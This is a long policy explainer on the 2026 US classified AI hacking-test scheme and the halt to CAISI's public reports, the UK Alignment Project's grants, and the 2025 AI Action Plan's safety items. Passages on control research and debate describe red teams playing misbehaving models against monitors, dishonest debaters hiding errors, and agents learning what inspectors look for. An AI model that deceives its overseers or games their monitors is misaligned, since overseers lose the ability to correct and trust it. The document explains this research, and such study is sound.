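
Trump signed the order that set up the scheme on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a new model. Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and the final order allows 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition after the review period was shortened.

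Much of the order is about defending computer systems, including those of rural hospitals and small banks. The testing scheme is in Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, and told them to consult several others.

| Agency or official | Part in the testing scheme |
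|---|---|
| NSA, in the Department of War | Designs the scheme with two other agencies; its director decides which models it covers |
| Treasury | Co-designs the scheme |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Co-designs the scheme; advises on which models it covers |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both in the White House | Advise on the design and on which models it covers |
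| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the design only |

The order doesn't mention the US centre by name. The scheme is supposed to work as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies, and the NSA's director decides.
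3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe it as a period before public release.

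Because the threshold depends on hacking alone, a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, or one that deceives its operators, would not be covered if it were bad at hacking. The new scheme therefore does not replace the US centre's work on biology and chemistry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to protection against threats such as cyber-attacks. It also notes that Trump did not define a covered model or provide any new money.

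The three lead agencies are unevenly equipped for the job. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI. The NSA largely escaped the cuts, although the administration removed some of its leaders in 2025.

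The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public has no right to see them. In the next sentence, Trump gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, and readers disagree about what that means. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks it means deciding whether a model is covered. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thinks the director also decides who may see the results.

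### Is the scheme voluntary?

Trump's order rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The White House presented this as a virtue in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasting it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without authority from a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

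Formally, a developer can decline to take part, or can release a model after 30 days even if the testers still have doubts. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Critics on the left and right say the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and cut off public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the export controls an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation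 for American Innovation, also argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system.

Both episodes happened before the new scheme began in August, but they show that the administration can press a developer in ways that are not in the order. The US centre had little to do with either decision. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls, and Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the centre's evaluations barely affected the outcome, which depended on a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

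### The halt to public reports

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s story, names only one of the officials who gave the instruction, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

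The administration never explained the decision publicly. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Unnamed sources told the *Journal* that officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute over who should control the work. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave work the US centre was already doing to a new group.

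On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, asking them to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to classified tests. He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. A Republican administration could accept this argument without agreeing to any regulation.

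The scope of the halt is harder to establish. The centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, and since October it has helped write guidance on agents that break their controls and issued a draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST also announced a new platform on 27 July for grading AI models in selected areas.

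The Associated Press reports later in the same story that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt therefore seems to apply to reviews of particular models, as the *Journal* first reported, and not to guidance or research on methods.

The GLM-5.2 report is still an exception, because it was a review of a particular model. The pause cannot simply have ended when the agencies finished the new scheme, since the report came out two weeks before their deadline. More likely, officials exempted Chinese models that anyone could already download. A report on such a model reveals no American company's secrets, and Trump had told the centre in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models. No official has confirmed an exemption.

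If it is right, the halt had less effect than the headlines suggested, because the centre had published no review of an American model since its first renaming. But it did stop the centre from starting to publish such reviews just as the models became more dangerous. The halt has also lasted longer than its stated purpose seems to justify. The agencies finished the scheme at the beginning of August, and three months later the Associated Press still described publication as stopped.

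### The framework that nobody outside can read

The scheme has two parts: the agencies' classified tests and a framework of rules for how developers submit a model, how the government must protect it, and who gets it early. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

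The administration invited a wider group of companies to a briefing the next day. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. Uninvited companies learned nothing about the framework's contents, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish them.

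Trump had ordered the agencies to classify the benchmarking process, but not the framework. The White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

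Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Based on press leaks, the AI Now Institute thinks the framework leaves out many of the core concerns about AI safety. That would be consistent with an order whose threshold depends on hacking, but outsiders can't check the claim against the framework's text.

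The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of government power. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had still not released the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not say which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

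The last question matters to the UK institute, which relies on American developers for early access. The agencies could include it as a trusted partner, or the framework's nondisclosure rules could make that access harder to get. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners, the British government did not reply.

### Three directors in four months

The US centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models since February.

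Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his main job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by 8 November.

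Despite the turnover at the top, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was carrying on with tests and research as before. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. The administration would have had little reason to keep him if it wanted to end all work on AI safety.

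Funding is a more lasting problem. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before. The budget has therefore not changed since the US body lost "Safety" from its name, although the centre now has agreements with five developers instead of two.

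The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much. These can both be right, depending on whether the centre's $10 million loan from a federal technology fund is counted. The loan is spread over two years and brings the centre's spending money for 2026 to about $15 million. The UK institute's £66 million is worth roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is 8.6 times the American appropriation and 5.7 times the total with the loan. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

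Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The experts it needs can earn far more at private companies, and he wanted to attract them for limited "tours of duty" in government. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, in line with its 2025 proposal for a single federal "front door".

### Closer to the White House

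The US centre's chain of command has also been changing. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story by the technology news site The Information. Cairncross, who had helped order the halt to public reports, would then supervise some of the people who write those reports.

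A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but neither shows that the centre has legally left NIST, and its website still lists it there.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar", to coordinate federal AI policy. The officials with the most say over AI testing now come largely from intelligence, cyber-security and the White House, while a measurement agency runs the centre's daily work.

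### Less independence or more influence?

Critics fear that politicians could now shape the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge of technology this powerful. Others worried that officials might alter or tone down results to please the AI industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one without published reports.

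The NSA poses a different problem because its director helps set the standard and also judges models against it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. For instance, if the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without a review, and only a small group of officials would know why.

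There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration lets the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election but withholds it from the Democrats. This is speculation about an administration the think tank opposes. Clear published rules would make such favouritism easier to spot.

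The argument for the new arrangement is that the centre's independence was worth little under the old one because decision-makers ignored it. In June it tested a model that the administration considered a serious threat, but it had almost no say in what happened next. Some observers told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Reuters also reports that the centre has a role in the new testing scheme, though the text of the order does not give it one.

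Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and developers could train their models on published test questions. The NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods from secret sources, so it can build tests that a civilian agency could not. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in one place creates a tempting target for spies.

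These arguments support classified tests, but not an unpublished framework. Publishing rules on confidentiality, or on what makes a company a trusted partner, would not help anyone break into a computer. The centre also doesn't need to withhold every result to protect secret tests, since both it and the UK institute have published hacking scores for named models without revealing attack methods.

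Liu's proposal would add an outside check while keeping the tests secret. The Defense Department would appoint research centres it already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's standards. The centres' staff already work in secure facilities, and the centres don't depend on money from the AI developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would require money and time, and time is short because a review lasts at most 30 days.

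The evidence up to early November favours the critics. Public reports have already been lost and the White House has tightened its control, while most of the promised benefits have not appeared. The centre still had no permanent director, and the Associated Press still gave its budget as $10 million. The claim that the centre has more influence is harder to judge, because the meetings where it might use that influence are private.

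In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte, the Republican who had wanted to rename the body in 2024, that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. That would make the centre harder for a president to abolish and give its staff a legal mandate. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the work would cost. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

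## What has the UK's Alignment Project paid for?

The Alignment Project has paid for about 60 research projects across eight countries, in fields from economics to the theory of machine learning. The UK institute launched this grant fund in July 2025, five months after dropping "Safety" from its name, to support outside research on alignment. Governments, companies and charities have put in more than £27 million. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but in August the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

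### Where the money came from

Kyle announced the fund on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million". His press release about the institute's new name had not mentioned loss of control, but he now described alignment as "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control".

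In February 2026, at the AI summit in India, ministers announced about £12 million more from new backers, the largest of them OpenAI.

| Backer | Kind of money | Announced contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | British government | No figure |
| UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British public research funders | No figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | Canadian government | C$1 million |
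| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australian government | No figure |
| OpenAI | AI company | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud-computing company | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic | AI company | Computing, no figure |
| Microsoft | Technology company | No figure |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Charities and philanthropic funds | No figure |
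| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Private investors | No figure |

The Canadian sum comes from the Government of Canada (2025), and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports Anthropic's part in the computing. OpenAI and AWS together account for up to £10.6 million. The announcements don't make clear whether the £27 million total includes AWS's credits, but if it does, £10.6 million is almost two-fifths of it.

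The British government has not itemised its share in these announcements, so outsiders can only calculate a maximum. Subtracting OpenAI's grant and the Canadian money from the total leaves at most about £21 million from British taxpayers, or £16 million if the total includes AWS's credits in full. The true figure must be lower, because ten other backers also contributed.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. Researchers can also get credits for cloud computing and commercial models, and advice from a member of the institute's alignment team. Private investors may put money into start-ups working on alignment.

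These grants are large by the institute's standards. Its first scheme, which the government announced at the Seoul summit in 2024, supported 20 projects on the risks of using AI in settings such as hospitals and power grids. A second, the Challenge Fund, opened less than three weeks after the renaming and offered up to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page.

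### How the institute chose the projects

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a deadline of 10 September for this stage and scheduled the results for a week later. The institute then asked the best applicants for a full proposal, and they had four weeks to improve their plans with a "research sponsor" before submitting it.

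The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about one in 13 of the original applications.

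Ministers announced the awards in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also said that a second round was "due to open this summer". The fund's website still included this plan in March. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page had changed to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. The institute does expect to run other academic grant schemes.

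### What the research agenda asks

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two main questions. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, which researchers call control. The second is how to build a system that doesn't try to.

Control research can pit a red team, which plays a misbehaving model, against a blue team, which designs monitors and restrictions to catch it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that no developer had such defences when the institute started this work, so its researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors.

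Work on the second question is more theoretical. The Alignment Project chose subjects that its staff thought the field underrated, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. AI companies mostly experiment on the models they have. Irving thinks these experiments may reveal little about systems far more capable than people, because human supervision could stop working at that point.

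Irving used the board game Go to explain the danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If developers train a program against one weak opponent for long enough, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and becomes a worse player. A model that learns from a less capable judge could similarly become good at pleasing the judge and bad at the real task. "Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors.

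### Debate between two models

Debate is one of the best-known ideas for scalable oversight. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano, now at the US centre, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that both models learn to argue honestly.

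Suppose the question is the total of a million receipts, which the judge has no time to add up. One debater gives the right total and the other a wrong one. The judge asks both for the subtotals of the first and second halves. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can read.

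Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are, gives a general version of this result. By reading a written proof, a judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a complicated board game if both players play perfectly.

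But real models are not perfectly skilled, and the receipts example works only because the honest debater knows which half is wrong. Beth Barnes found this difficulty at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several loopholes in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make a long, plausible argument with a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake should be easy to point out.

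Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, an honest debater who picks a step at random for the judge to check has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. The judge cannot reject every long argument that a debater finds suspicious, because many true conclusions also need long arguments.

In June 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find a mistake. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

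In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. The prover would have to defend the argument by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which is hard to do reliably without knowing where the mistake is.

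The three researchers proved that under this method an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because raising each estimate from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the chance that everything is true from 37 to about 90 per cent. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument, and for some true claims there may not be one.

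Irving evidently regards this as partial progress, since he said a year later that there was still no good solution. Other approaches in which models help to supervise models could face the same problem. In practice, current models also lose accuracy after a few rounds of debate, whereas people can argue for hours, so experiments can't yet test the situation the theory describes. Training may also fail to produce the honest behaviour that would be each model's best strategy in theory.

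The fund's agenda has many questions about debate, partly because the AI Security Institute's own researchers had already worked on it, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. The three grants the institute described when it announced the awards are on other subjects.

### Three of the grants

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is using its grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system records the source and reliability of web information, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to learn bad habits from human writing. Another part divides the reasoning between a component that suggests hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.

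LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, so that it should judge claims without pursuing its own goals. A checker with no goals would have less reason to deceive anyone. The design still depends on the written exchange accurately describing what the components are doing, and the institute's own monitoring study gives reason to doubt that models' written reasoning is always accurate.

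Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect behaviour. Auction designers, for example, look for rules under which bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them. Bergemann and Morris are applying similar methods to AI systems to study, among other things, what happens when a system keeps adapting to its user's preferences.

The economists are also studying "memory design". A developer can erase an AI agent's memory of an inspection, which is impossible with a human employee, and this might stop the agent from learning what inspectors look for. If the economists can work out when forgetting makes agents behave better, developers would have a tool they could use without understanding the model's internals.

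Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. A standard optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill, where lower ground means fewer errors on the training task. The ball loses energy until it settles in one of many valleys, and researchers find it hard to predict where it will stop. Two models could make equally few errors in training and still behave differently afterwards.

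Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy to friction. Its movement follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to end up in different kinds of places. The Stanford team will test whether this works on larger models, and whether it can steer training towards an aligned solution when a misaligned one is simpler. The theory of the optimiser is much more developed than the evidence that it can steer training this way.

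Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian money supports four further projects with up to C$165,000 a year each. If all four received the maximum, the C$1 million would last about 18 months. The recipients include Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who work on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure, according to their Canadian research institute, Amii (2026).

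The funded projects have had little time to produce results. In August 2026, six months after the awards, the fund's overview page listed the number of projects and the amount of funding but no findings.

### The fund beside other budgets

The institute spends much more on its own work than the fund gives away. DSIT (2025) planned a budget of £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a cut of about 9 per cent, before inflation, in funding that the department said was to "maintain current operations".

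In October 2026 the government allocated £120 million to the institute for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). EconoTimes gives no period for this money. The sum equals two years of the budget already planned, so some or all of it may not be new.

| Programme | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
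| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round, awarded February 2026 |
| UK institute | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025–26, then to 2029–30 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million at the start | Several years from 2024 |
| Resolution | $160 million, or about £123 million | Announced July 2026 |

ARIA is a British agency that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. It supports the Alignment Project, but its own Safeguarded AI programme began with more than twice as much money. The programme's researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system's actions will stay within safe limits. They build a model of the setting where the AI will work, such as an electricity grid, and define precisely what counts as safe there. A separate program then checks the proof.

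This could make even an untrustworthy AI useful, as long as the model of the setting is accurate. A power grid is much easier to model than the setting of an agent that writes emails and negotiates with people. ARIA's total budget is due to grow from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, so the British government could afford a larger alignment fund if it made one a priority.

### Irving's departure and Resolution

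Irving is no longer the institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. The institute's *About* page still listed him as chief scientist in June 2026, but he spoke of his time there in the past tense when Reed, a former colleague, interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June.

That month Irving and six others launched Resolution, a non-profit research organisation first called Sequent. They believe developers may build AI far more capable than people within a few years, and that the developers' experiments are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. Resolution will pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, expecting some to fail. It also plans to use AI heavily for the research, because a computer can check a mathematical proof more reliably than it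 can assess a vague research idea.

The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they found only reasons for pessimism. Irving did not cite frustration with government as a reason for leaving. He told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, where he thought another researcher would make more difference.

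In July, Resolution received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Even the guaranteed part is about three times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

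Some of the people who ran the institute's fund have left for the new organisation. Two of its other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers followed. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. The second round disappeared from the fund's website between March and August, when this team was leaving.

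The departures probably contributed, though the institute has not confirmed this. There was other upheaval at the time. Burnham abolished the science department in July, and the institute got a new director in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Whatever the cause, the government seems to have lost some of its ability to run alignment grants just as private funding for the same research was growing quickly.

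### Is £27 million too little?

Critics have called the fund too small since it began. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and was probably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the later £27 million "a rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development.

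Quinn's comparison is not very informative, because much of the money for AI development buys chips and data centres, whereas a mathematician working on debate needs a salary and a modest amount of computing. Resolution's founders also say that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how much money the field can use well. If so, a fund ten times larger might not have found ten times as many good projects.

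The first round suggests, however, that the institute could have spent more, because it had good proposals that it could not afford to fund until OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support. The grant was £5.6 million, enough for about 12 projects of average size.

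The timing of the funding may matter more than its size. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, although he hopes he is wrong. The first round took almost seven months from launch to award. If Irving is right, the institute has time for very few such rounds, and skipping one is a serious loss. If powerful AI takes decades, bringing economists and physicists into the field could be well worth £27 million even if most of their first projects fail.

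### Should AI companies help to pay?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the fund, and the institute tests all three companies' models. Two of the fund's seven expert advisers also have ties to AI developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. A company could use its gifts to influence which research gets done, or to make a government tester reluctant to criticise it.

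OpenAI replies that its money does not influence how the institute selects projects. Reviewers had already vetted the proposals that OpenAI's money went to, which supports this claim. The fund's choice of subjects is also reassuring, because a company trying to steer the research towards its own needs would probably not have picked complexity theory and the economics of forgetting. OpenAI argues that outsiders should test ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

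Taking the money is also arguably fair, since the companies create the risk and can easily afford to contribute. Without their contributions, taxpayers would have to pay more or the fund would support fewer projects. Computing is harder to replace than cash, because a university may have no other way to run experiments on large models.

A clearer conflict of interest in the first round involves Bengio, who advises the fund and founded a non-profit that received one of its grants. The institute says its advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, while reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so he may have had no part in the decision. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the conflict.

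The companies' influence could grow if there is another round. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the money that the fund added in February 2026, after the institute had set the agenda and vetted the proposals. Next time, the institute would have to plan its budget knowing that OpenAI might not give again. If the British government published the size of its own contribution, readers could work out how many grants it could still afford without OpenAI's money.

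## What came of the research and testing items in the 2025 US AI Action Plan?

The Trump administration has acted on many of the safety-related items in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, mainly by continuing tests that the US centre already ran. The biggest new research effort, a programme called AI Forge, is meant to make AI models easier to understand and control. It had attracted 129 institutions by August 2026, but the government does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. There is also no sign of the government hackathon or the national research strategy that the White House recommended.

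The plan aims to win what the White House called a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprints in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments from its researchers, compares the contest with the space race. The Wilson Center's audit, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counts 103 recommendations, on subjects ranging from permits for data centres to fake evidence in court. The safety items are scattered among them.

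### What the White House recommended

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names an agency for nearly every safety item but gives no sum of money for any of them. The only schedule it sets is for the US centre to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluations. The lack of sums is unsurprising, because a president can't appropriate money without Congress, and agencies could spend budgets they already had. Leaving out dates was a choice, since a president can set deadlines for agencies, as Trump did when his June 2026 order on classified testing gave three of them 60 days.

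| Recommendation | Agencies named | What followed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with the US centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | AI Forge, with a research agenda and a call for proposals | Under way, no sign of awards |
| Priority for the same subjects in a new national AI research strategy | None for this item; the White House science office leads the strategy | Public comments in 2025 | No sign of a published strategy |
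| Hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSF, US centre | A smaller competition involving the US centre | No sign of the event itself |
| Better methods for measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Energy, NSF | Draft guidance from the US centre; a new NIST testing platform | Under way |
| Places to try out AI systems in realistic settings | Energy, NSF | NSF money for several fields | Partly done |
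| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | US centre, with other agencies | Agreements with five developers | Continuing, mostly unpublished |
| Tests of adversaries' models | US centre, with national security agencies | Reports on Chinese models | Continuing, published |
| Enforced screening of orders for synthetic DNA | None | Rules from 2024 still apply | No public sign of new enforcement by August |
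| Sharing of data on suspicious DNA customers | White House science office | Nothing public | No public sign of it by August |
| Standards for responding to AI incidents | NIST, including the US centre | Guidance on incidents during training | Partly done |

The Wilson Center's audit covers the whole plan up to 27 August 2026. It classes seven recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented, nine as in progress and the other 33 as impossible to verify from public evidence. An agency could complete a recommendation by publishing the right document or opening the right programme, so these figures measure activity better than results.

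### Why the White House wanted to see inside models

The White House argues for interpretability research mostly on military grounds. Engineers know in general how a language model works, but often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The White House concluded that this unpredictability makes models hard to use in defence or anywhere else where lives are at stake.

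Suppose an intelligence analyst runs a satellite photograph through a model, which flags a hidden missile launcher. The model may have recognised the launcher. But if most of the launchers in its training photographs stood in snow, it may have learned to detect snow instead. Either method works in a northern winter, but detecting snow fails in a desert. The analyst can't tell which method the model is using because they see only the answer.

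An interpretability researcher would look inside the model for the patterns of activity that accompany the answer. If one of them seems to represent snow, the researcher can suppress it and show the model the same photograph again. If the model no longer reports a launcher, the researcher has good evidence that the answer depended on the snow, and the analyst knows not to rely on the model in the desert.

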